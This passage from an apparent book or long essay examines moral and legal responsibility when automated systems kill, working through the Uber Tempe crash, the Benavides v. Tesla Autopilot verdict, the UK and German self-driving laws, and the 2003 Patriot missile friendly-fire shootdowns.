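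The managers also had far more time than she did. They could take months over their decisions, and they knew that some of their drivers used phones. Anyone who relies on one person's attention as the last protection against a death should check whether that person is paying attention, and Uber already had the recordings to do so. Whether this was a crime is a separate question, but the supervisor model gives no reason to hold only the person in the driver's seat answerable.

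In Nyholm's Google example, one organisation employed both the test driver and the engineers and could answer for all of them. Uber was in the same position, and to some extent it did answer, by giving investigators its data, explaining its design and changing how it ran its tests. But the criminal case dealt only with Vasquez, and her trial would have been about what she did, not why Uber had put her in the car alone.

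### An attentive driver who is still too late

Suppose Vasquez had been watching the road with her foot above the brake, and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked truck half a second before impact. Vasquez would have owed the police and Herzberg's family an account of what she saw and did, and the account would have cleared her. There would have been no responsibility gap, because the driver of an ordinary car could not have stopped either.

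The case is harder if Vasquez sees Herzberg four seconds ahead. The driver of an ordinary car would brake at once, but Vasquez is supervising a car that normally brakes for itself, so she waits for it to do so. According to the NTSB, Uber expected its drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and the software gave no signal when it began its one-second pause. By the time she realises the car won't brake, it is too late for her to stop it.

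A driver who waited that long in an ordinary car would be at fault, but Vasquez would be much less so, or not at all, because she was doing what her employer had asked. She would still be answerable, and she could explain why she waited. Blame would then depend on what was done by the people who told drivers to wait and designed a pause with no alarm. They might be blameless too if they had measured how long drivers take to notice that a car is not braking and had allowed enough time for it. Given the NTSB's findings on Uber's risk assessment, they probably could not have shown this.

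*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes an interview study of 26 safety drivers who braked or took over early because they had learned not to trust the software. This may prevent crashes, but it can also hide the software's faults from the people who could fix them. A company that wants to know how its car behaves in an emergency has a reason to discourage early braking, while the public has a reason to want more of it. It would be unfair to leave each driver to settle that conflict in the second or two before a crash.

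Mukherjee and colleagues also discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Rachum-Twaig and Perl to create a legal role of "supervisor" for such drivers, whose liability would depend on whether the car had given them adequate alerts. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact would not be adequate for any driver. Under such a rule, an attentive Vasquez would have a good defence, but the real Vasquez would have a weaker one because she could have seen Herzberg without any alarm.

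## Cars that drive part of the way: dividing responsibility between driver and maker

Uber employed both the safety driver and the engineers of its test car. When the driver is a customer, the maker can argue that the crash was the customer's fault alone. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami rejected that argument and found Tesla one-third responsible for a crash that killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, although the driver admitted that he had not been watching the road.

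### The crash on Card Sound Road

George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, partly to help with a 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo in Florida. After dark on 25 April, he was a few miles from home using Autopilot, which steered the car and kept its distance from traffic ahead. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Autopilot would not go faster than 45 miles per hour on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 while Autopilot kept steering.

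Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Washington Examiner's *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash* reports that the couple had been looking at the stars. Angulo survived with severe injuries.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I wasn't looking." He later agreed he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, that gave him about 11 seconds, far longer than Vasquez had in Tempe.

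The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it neither braked nor sounded an alarm. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether his foot on the accelerator had also disabled the emergency brakes.

He had misused Autopilot before, with 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in three months. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the night of the crash he had already struck out once and was one warning away from a second strikeout. Tesla had all this in its data but did not train him or significantly restrict his use of the system. Uber similarly had recordings of Vasquez that nobody reviewed.

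### The case against the maker

Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla. Tesla (2025), in a motion for a new trial, lists the three design faults they alleged:

1. Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, although the owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads.
2. The car checked for hands on the wheel and did not use a camera to see whether the driver was watching the road.
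3. The emergency brakes responded only to obstacles in the car's own lane.

The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing had taught drivers to trust the car too much. Tesla stated in one commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, compared human drivers to elevator operators and predicted that human intervention would soon make cars less safe. In the remarks quoted in the court's order, Musk expected Tesla to check for hands on the wheel for at least another six months, so the order overstates his position when it summarises it as a claim that Autopilot needed no driver monitoring.

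McGee testified that he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving it without using their hands, but there is no evidence that he saw the commercial or heard Musk. He knew that the car would not stop for stop signs and that driving safely was his job. He also believed that it would not hit a parked car.

Unlike Matthias's exploding candle, McGee's car may have worked exactly as its maker designed it. Under the Florida law the plaintiffs relied on, a court can still find the design itself defective, using one of two tests. The first is whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The second is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and whether leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Under either test, the court judges the design by the knowledge and technology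 available when the maker built the product.

Tesla argued that no car built in 2019 would have stopped for McGee, who had one hand on the wheel and a foot on the accelerator. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) adds that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for threats that aren't there and cause a collision behind it. Uber's engineers also worried about false alarms. These arguments answer the third complaint well but the first poorly. Autopilot could already tell what kind of road it was on, because it capped its speed at 45 mph there. Tesla could presumably have made it refuse to steer there too, and the manual shows that the company did not intend it to steer on such roads.

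Tesla's case is stronger on what caused the crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. One of those experts, Mary Cummings, thought McGee reached for his phone because he assumed the car would cope. McGee never testified to that, and Cummings had no study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused people. The federal road safety regulator did find the name misleading. A survey Tesla commissioned in Germany also found some confusion, but only 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

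### Sixty-seven per cent and thirty-three

The jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share came to $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

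Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Failing that, they asked it to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million.

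The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis and points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But the driver's larger share of the fault does not excuse Tesla's conduct. A better argument for Tesla is that Florida reserves punitive damages for conduct close to manslaughter. In 2025, a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, on evidence that Tesla calls materially identical.

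According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, an earlier jury had found Tesla blameless for a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver suing the company had been drinking. The Florida case was the first in which the victim was a third party. This difference matters morally as well as legally. A company can fairly leave some of the risk to a buyer it has warned, but Benavides Leon had not agreed to anything. If Tesla owed her a duty to design the car carefully, it could not meet that duty by telling McGee to pay attention.

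### Tracking and tracing

The percentages divide the fault for one crash, but an engineer cannot use them to decide how much control a driver should have. The most developed philosophical answer comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* and extend it to cars.

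They borrow from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for everyday actions. On that theory, a person controls what she does if the process behind it would respond to strong reasons to act differently, and if the process is her own. A man whose agoraphobia keeps him from going into the street to help someone lacks the first kind of control. Someone who acts after being brainwashed lacks the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the theory into two conditions:

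1. **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
2. **Tracing.** Its behaviour must lead back to at least one human involved in its design or use. That person must be able to understand what the system can do and how it may affect the world. She must also be able to understand that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects.

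To respond in this sense, a system has to do more than get the right result. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that someone knows a thing only if she would not believe it if it were false, and the tracking condition applies the same test to machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to work, but it was recognising the snow behind the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

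The reasons need not be those of the person using the machine. A car that will not exceed the speed limit when its driver is late may be tracking the reasons of the lawmakers who set the limit. The reasons also need not be good. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich uses a different notion of control, which concerns what a commander can bring about or prevent.

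Tracing can base a person's responsibility on an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive properly when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink. Tracing can also make other people responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who are supposed to check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must make that check possible. If the pilot checked properly and still could not prevent an accident, the people who designed or maintained the plane may be responsible.

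The same person has to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think this arguably leaves a responsibility gap, even though everyone acted in good faith and each half of the condition is met by somebody.

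### A car that changes hands

Suppose Leila owns a car that drives itself on motorways, and she drives it everywhere else. We can apply the two conditions to this case in four steps.

Whose reasons the car should respond to depends on who is driving. When Leila drives, the car should respond to her, within the law. When the car drives itself, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it should always follow the traffic rules and sometimes unwritten conventions, such as letting another driver merge. It need not follow Leila's own standard for how close is too close.

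Second, we test tracking by changing the facts and the reasons and seeing how the car responds. If a ladder falls off a lorry ahead, does the car slow down? If Leila's passenger feels ill, can she make the car pull over? A car might pass these tests on the motorway and fail on a street with cyclists, whom its software often misses. The engineers could improve the software or stop the car from driving itself on such streets. Restricting Autopilot to the roads specified in Tesla's manual would have been a similar solution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept changes to the environment, such as separate lanes for automated vehicles.

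Third, we look at the change of driver at the end of the motorway, when the car asks Leila to take over. She has been reading and needs time to see what is around her. If the car stops responding to traffic as soon as it asks, neither she nor the software will be responding properly during those seconds. To satisfy the tracking condition, the car must keep driving safely until she is ready, or stop safely if she never is.

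Fourth, we trace the behaviour back to a person. On ordinary roads that is normally Leila. On the motorway it might be a safety manager at the maker, if she knows what the software can't do and understands that people may hold her responsible for it. For the handover it can be Leila only if she knows which tasks the car has left to her and can do them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore want training and licences suited to these cars, and research on whether drivers are able and motivated in practice to do their part.

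A driver can have her hand on the wheel and still fail both conditions. A sensor that detects a hand does not detect attention, just as the wolf software did not detect wolves. The sensor would register the same thing whether Leila was watching the road or looking at her lap, so the car cannot respond to the difference. McGee was steering with one hand while he searched for his phone with the other. Tesla is right that the car was responding to his foot, but that is not the same as responding to his reasons, which presumably included wanting not to kill anyone.

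McGee also resembles the commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates his weapon. He knew that driving was his job, but he thought the car would not hit a parked vehicle. If Tesla's engineers knew better but regarded the driving as his responsibility, then neither he nor they met both halves of the tracing condition.

This does not excuse him. He chose to take his eyes off the road after 23 strikeouts, and we can trace the crash to that choice as we trace a drunk driver's crash to his drinking. An ordinary car would have responded no better to his reasons while his foot was on the accelerator. But we don't have to stop tracing at the first responsible person, and we can also trace this crash to whoever decided that Autopilot should work on that road.

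### Whether the conditions are too vague

Tesla could accept both conditions and deny breaching them. McGee had a manual, a message on his screen and three months of experience, so Tesla could argue that he was "in the position to understand" the car. The plaintiffs could reply that Tesla had not given him a proper understanding of the car if he believed it would brake for a parked SUV. The theory may seem too vague to use, since both sides can endorse it and its two conditions do not specify how much a driver must understand or how reliably a car must respond.

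Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that whether a system meets the tracking condition depends on which reasons count as relevant, whose they are and how much responsiveness is sufficient. They argue that these criteria should vary with the machine and its setting. A robot in a hospital should be more responsive to signs of distress than one in a shop, and a car does not need to respond to the laws of war. People can therefore agree on the condition and still disagree about which values a machine should follow. That seems right, since a definition of control should not by itself determine how cautiously cars must drive.

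In *Meaningful human control* (2023), Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues try to make the conditions more concrete by proposing four properties for designers to aim at. First, designers should state explicitly the situations in which a system may morally operate. Second, a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. Third, humans and machines should understand each other well enough. Fourth, there should be clear links from the machine's actions to people aware of their responsibility. These properties still need thresholds, but they are easier to check. For the second, for example, a maker could measure how often drivers notice that the car has stopped responding to traffic.

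The conditions are therefore more useful before a crash than after one. An engineer who asks what her sensor detects may find a fault in time to fix it, even if she can't say exactly how good the sensor has to be. But a court deciding who is responsible needs an exact standard, as does a driver who wants to know whether she may read while the car drives.

### The British user-in-charge

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Autopilot as McGee used it would fail this test because it needed a driver to watch the road, so he would remain an ordinary driver under the Act, with all of a driver's duties. The Act has no separate category for someone who lets the car drive but must supervise it at every moment.

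When a feature passes the test, the government can authorise it for use with someone in the driving seat. While the feature is on, that person is the "user-in-charge" under the Act, provided she is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. She cannot be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or going through a red light. She keeps a driver's other duties, including insurance, and must be fit to drive in case she has to take over. McGee would have had trouble claiming this immunity even in an authorised car, because he was pressing the accelerator.

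The user's duty to take over begins when the car issues a "transition demand". The Act does not fix a number of seconds, but the user must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. Some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator needed more than 20 seconds, so a period that suits the average driver may be too short for others. If the user does not take over in time, the car must deal with that safely, for example by stopping, but she loses her immunity and may be prosecuted as a driver would be.

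A company called the authorised self-driving entity, usually the maker or the software developer, is responsible for keeping the car driving safely and legally. It must be of good repute and have the money and competence for the job. If the car breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or withdraw the authorisation. For journeys with no user-in-charge, a separate licensed operator must oversee the vehicle and deal with problems.

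Under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an injured person does not have to prove any of these people at fault. The insurer of a car that was driving itself pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker. In Florida, Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021 and was still in court five years later.

The 2024 Act also makes it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to make people think it can drive itself when it is not authorised to. Prosecutors would not need to show that a particular driver had seen the advertisement, which was a weak point in the case against Tesla.

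Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, and to permit small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026. On that timetable, no one in a private car in Britain can rely on the immunity in late 2026.

### Germany's supervisor outside the car

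Germany divides responsibility differently. Since 2017 its Road Traffic Act has allowed the driver of a highly automated car to turn away from the traffic while the car drives. She must take over without delay when the car prompts her to, and also when obvious circumstances should make her realize that the system can no longer handle the driving. The British user-in-charge does not have this second duty. The duty helps when the software fails to detect its own failure, as Uber's did, but it also means that a German driver cannot be sure that she may ignore the road until she hears an alarm.

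A 2021 amendment covers vehicles with no driver at all, which may operate only in areas that the authorities have approved. Each must have a technical supervisor, a human being who can switch off the automated driving from outside and approve manoeuvres. She does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, and her duties mostly begin with a signal from it:

- If the vehicle cannot continue by itself, for instance because a delivery van is blocking the lane, it proposes a manoeuvre. She assesses the situation and decides whether to approve it.
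- If the vehicle signals that she should deactivate it, she must do so immediately.
- If it reports a technical problem, she must assess the report and take any measures needed for safety.
- If it has stopped itself in a safe state, she must contact the passengers at once and arrange whatever help is necessary.

The vehicle must also refuse a manoeuvre from the supervisor if it would endanger people, and stop safely instead. This complicates Nyholm's ladder of agency, on which a supervised agent defers to someone who can overrule it. The supervisor can always overrule the vehicle to stop it, but not always to make it move. This makes sense because she sees the street through cameras and may miss a child the vehicle's sensors have detected.

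| Who | Duty | What triggers it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British user-in-charge | Take control of the car | A transition demand | Enacted, with the full scheme due in the second half of 2027 |
| British authorised self-driving entity | Ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally | Authorisation, after which the duty is continuous | The same |
| German technical supervisor | Assess manoeuvres, deactivate the vehicle, respond to faults and contact passengers | Usually a signal from the vehicle | In force since July 2021, for approved areas |

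The technical supervisor is a named person whose task is one people can do. She does not have to watch constantly for rare emergencies or react to them within a second. But because she waits for the vehicle to signal her, she cannot protect against errors it fails to detect. If it mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and drives on, nothing triggers a call to her. She could then answer only for what she did afterwards, and the maker and the vehicle's keeper would have to answer questions about the crash itself. German law makes the keeper liable without proof of fault and responsible for ensuring that someone supervises the vehicle.

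### When a company answers in place of a person

Moving responsibility from the driver to a company has advantages. Tesla could see 23 strikeouts in McGee's records and compare them with other drivers', whereas he knew only his own habits. A company can correct every car at once and pay for injuries that would bankrupt most drivers. It is also harder to make a driver into a moral crumple zone if the law already allowed her not to watch the road.

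Drivers can lie about a crash, but the company also has reasons to explain as little as possible, and it is more likely than the driver to hold the only detailed record. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the judge in the Florida case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had argued in its motion that the court had earlier found no bad faith in its handling of the data.

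The British Act tries to prevent this by making it a crime for an authorised company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information. The penalties are heavier if a death or serious injury follows, and managers can be personally guilty. Government inspectors will also investigate incidents to find their causes, without assigning blame. These powers may matter more to a bereaved family than the insurer's prompt payment. A quick settlement compensates the family but can leave them without the explanation that a trial would have forced the company to give. In Florida, the lawsuit revealed the strikeouts and the missing data.

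If a British self-driving car kills a pedestrian, the insurer will pay and the company may lose its authorisation, but if every engineer took proper care and the company was candid, there may be nobody who deserves punishment. A family who would have seen a careless driver convicted may feel that a fine is only a cost of doing business. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and the Act makes it more visible by shielding the driver from prosecution, since she is the one person a court could otherwise have convicted. Prosecuting her anyway would be worse, because she was entitled to look away from the road.

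Lawmakers could also reduce the company's liability without making anyone else responsible. A Florida bill would have limited what makers of advanced driving systems owe after a crash and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. Tesla and its supporters argue that large awards will discourage makers from adding features that save lives. They may be right, and that is a reason to limit punitive damages or to tell makers clearly what the law expects. It is a weaker reason to limit compensation, because if neither the driver nor the maker pays for an injury, the person the car hit bears the cost.

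## Missile crews and commanders of autonomous weapons

A driver who doubts her car can usually brake without making things worse, but a missile crew that holds its fire may let through an enemy missile that kills people. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army crews using the Patriot air-defence system shot down two aircraft from their own side, killing three airmen. The crews had largely done what the Army had taught them to do. To explain the deaths, investigators had to look at the earlier choices of the people who had set up the software, written the rules for firing and decided how much to leave to the machine.

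### Two aircraft in eleven days

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and fires missiles at those classified as hostile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s and later studied the 2003 shootdowns for the Army, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is "in the loop". In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it, which leaves the operator only "on the loop".

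The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, the Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The battery sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the two airmen knowing.

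The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British inquiry found several other contributing factors, most of them outside the crew's control:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.
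- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had only a radio link through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
- The battery lacked one of the sets of codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves.
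- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a chance to check before the system fired again, so they left it in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. On 2 April, near Karbala in central Iraq, Patriot operators again reported an incoming missile. Hawley attributes this report to radar interference. At the command centre, the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. There was no enemy missile, and the Patriot missile's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

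The military's public summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the military found that two batteries and the command centre had all mistaken the jet itself for a missile. Each report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch. But according to a passage quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the centre ordered a battery "to launch status" without following the proper procedure, which is closer to Hawley's version. The difference matters for blame because in one account the officer decided to fire on bad information, and in the other he didn't know he was firing.

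An Army board recommended a reprimand for this officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight. According to NBC News, White's father said the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after his son saw them launch. The officer had the power to abort, but he could hardly have used it, because in that time he would have had to realise that his order had fired a missile, work out that the target was false, and stop the missile.

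### Why the crews trusted the computer

Patriot did well against ballistic missiles, which the Army had sent it to stop. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the same 30 days. The operating procedure was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, which suits heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

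Suppose the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. Across 41,000 flights, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. An operator told only that the software was 99.99% accurate would not expect so many false alarms. In the actual conflict, US Patriot units made eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft.

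Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an older system the United States built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley thinks the mode was reasonable there, because time would be short and tolerance for risk high. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where more objects are in the air and more of them are ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They began using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because those engagements were too fast for a person to take part in each step. The Army came out of the war confident in the system, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.

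Hawley warned of the risks of this course in a 1992 paper. Tests also showed that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. But Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, found that this information never reached operator training or battle procedures. He traces the crews' failings to decisions that designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills", and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

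### Who answered for the deaths

US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado. No one faced charges or discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). A spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18. A British coroner, however, called the Tornado deaths "entirely avoidable", the BBC reported.

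Leaving the missile crew that shot down the Tornado unpunished seems right. They had one minute, a screen that showed a missile, no reply from the aircraft and a rule that let them fire. They owed an account of what they did, and they had a good one. That account leads to those who chose criteria broad enough to fit a descending Tornado and those who sent the battery into action without its communications equipment. Those people had months or years to decide, much as Uber's managers did when they took the second person out of the test car.

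The commanders also had the authority to run the system another way. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. There were no more Patriot launches in that war. Hawley points out that asking permission often takes too long when a ballistic missile is coming, and that luckily no more came. The automatic mode protected soldiers, so the commanders who had relied on it were not simply careless. But they have to justify using it so much among thousands of friendly aircraft, with crews who had not learned when to doubt it.

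The Army has since added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2013 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still found the training inadequate for complex engagements.

### Controlling a risk without choosing the target

A Patriot crew at least sees a track on a screen before the missile launches, but a drone that has lost contact with its base may pick a target that no human has seen. Sparrow concluded that nobody could then be responsible for an unlawful killing, because the commander does not control the drone's choices. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that the commander does have some control, which may be enough to make her responsible.

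He proposes a demanding definition, robust tracking control. A commander has this kind of control over an outcome if:

1. There is an order she can give.
2. If she gave it, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation.
3. If she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

The last two conditions exclude coincidences. A commander does not control an explosion that follows an order if a small change in the weather would have prevented it, or if it would have happened without the order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires a machine to respond to moral reasons, whereas Himmelreich requires only that the outcome follow the order.

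We can apply the definition to two cases. In the first, the commander tells a reliable drone to bomb a particular compound at a set time. In the second, she tells it to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it.

| Order | Outcome | If she gives the order | If she withholds it | Does she control it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the compound | The drone bombs the compound | It happens | It does not happen | Yes |
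| Patrol and engage | The drone bombs one particular group of soldiers | It may or may not happen | It does not happen | No |
| Patrol and engage | The drone puts people in the region at risk | It happens | It does not happen | Yes |

Suppose that on patrol the drone mistakes soldiers who are trying to surrender for a legitimate target and kills them. The commander did not control whether those soldiers died, because in similar situations the drone would have attacked someone else or no one. But she did control whether the drone endangered anyone in the region, and Himmelreich argues that she can be responsible for that.

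Strictly, he describes the outcome the commander controls as the drone going out and then bombing either some target or none. This covers everything that could happen once the drone has left, so controlling that outcome amounts to controlling whether to send the drone. That is enough to refute the claim that a commander has no relevant control, because she can be asked to justify sending something dangerous among people. It may still seem too little to settle an argument about responsibility for killing.

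### A trilemma about the dead soldiers

Most people would want to hold the commander responsible for the deaths themselves, not just for the danger. Himmelreich shows that this wish conflicts with two other plausible claims. The three cannot all be true:

1. The commander did not control whether these soldiers died.
2. Responsibility for something requires control over it.
3. The commander is responsible for these soldiers' deaths.

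Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Fischer and Ravizza's weaker notion of control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrowed, may let us deny the first. People who believe in moral luck deny the second, as do those who trace responsibility back to an earlier choice, such as a drunk driver's choice to drink.

Himmelreich rejects the third. He imagines a killer who starts a machine that will kill exactly one of two people at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies, but not which one. Nobody would excuse him just because the machine selected the victim. Himmelreich thinks the killer's responsibility for the outcome he did control is enough to support everything we want to say against him.

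The killer meant someone to die, though, whereas the commander did not want to kill soldiers who had surrendered. Himmelreich therefore adds the example of a mountain rescue. A climber will die without help, so the head of the rescue team sends rangers up, although everyone knows it is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team has to answer for taking the risk, even if it was the right decision and she deserves no blame. She would deserve blame if she had been reckless or negligent.

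Armies test their weapons, so Himmelreich expects commanders to know that a drone will sometimes make mistakes, and how often. The Patriot case is a reason to be cautious about that expectation, because the Army's tests had found the problem but the crews never heard about it. If someone withholds test results that a commander has asked for, more of the blame belongs to the person who withheld them.

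### When answering for the risk is not enough

Suppose two commanders send identical drones to patrol neighbouring valleys, with the same orders and the same information. One drone kills three soldiers who have surrendered, and the other returns without firing. On Himmelreich's view, both commanders are responsible for the same thing, the risk they imposed. This view is right about blame only if luck makes no difference to how much blame a person deserves, a question that Vasquez's case did not settle.

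The families are owed more than blame. The mother of one of the dead soldiers wants to know why the drone took her son for a target, and the commander's reasons for sending it don't explain that. Himmelreich allows that a commander may have to apologise to the people she has harmed. She would not owe the same apology to soldiers in the other valley, who ran the same risk and lived. So the deaths determine whom she must answer to and for what, even if they don't add to her blame. She may not know why the drone fired, but because she gave the order, she should make sure someone examines its records and tells the mother what they find.

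White's family waited more than 20 months for a summary of the inquiry into his death, and The Washington Post reports that it did not explain why the operators were fooled. His father, a former combat pilot, did not want anyone punished. "I personally do not hold these young men responsible," he said. Danaher expects people to look for someone who deserves to suffer when a machine kills. White's father did not, but a family can still be owed an explanation when it does not want punishment.

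The Tornado case also shows that control alone does not determine how much blame someone deserves. The crew nearly had robust tracking control over the aircraft's destruction, because their missile was very likely to hit it and it would probably have landed safely if they had not fired. The people who set the criteria and the training controlled only a general risk to friendly aircraft. Yet the crew deserve less blame, because they had one minute to discover a mistake that the others had years to prevent. This is consistent with Himmelreich's view that control is only part of what makes someone responsible.

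He also limits his claim to cases in which using the weapon puts people at risk and not using it does not. Patriot commanders had no safe alternative, because switching the system off would have exposed soldiers to ballistic missiles. They could choose only which people to endanger and how much. They can still answer for that choice, but they have to justify how they balanced the two risks.

### Why a weapon is no subordinate

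Military law already holds commanders responsible for some violence they did not order. Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, also called command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of her subordinates' crimes because she failed to act. International treaties and courts word it differently, but the doctrine has three basic elements:

1. The commander had a superior's relationship to a subordinate, with effective control over him.
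2. She knew that he had committed a crime or was about to, or the law treats her as if she knew. For military commanders, the International Criminal Court asks whether she should have known.
3. She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or to see that it was punished.

The legal scholars Buchan and Tsagourias argue that command responsibility can apply to autonomous weapons, with the commander as supervisor, because she can direct a weapon, restrict it to an area or withdraw it, much as she can a soldier. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that commanders make such decisions about all their weapons, including howitzers, which no one considers subordinates. Courts assess effective control by looking at powers such as those to promote, discipline and investigate, which make sense only between people.

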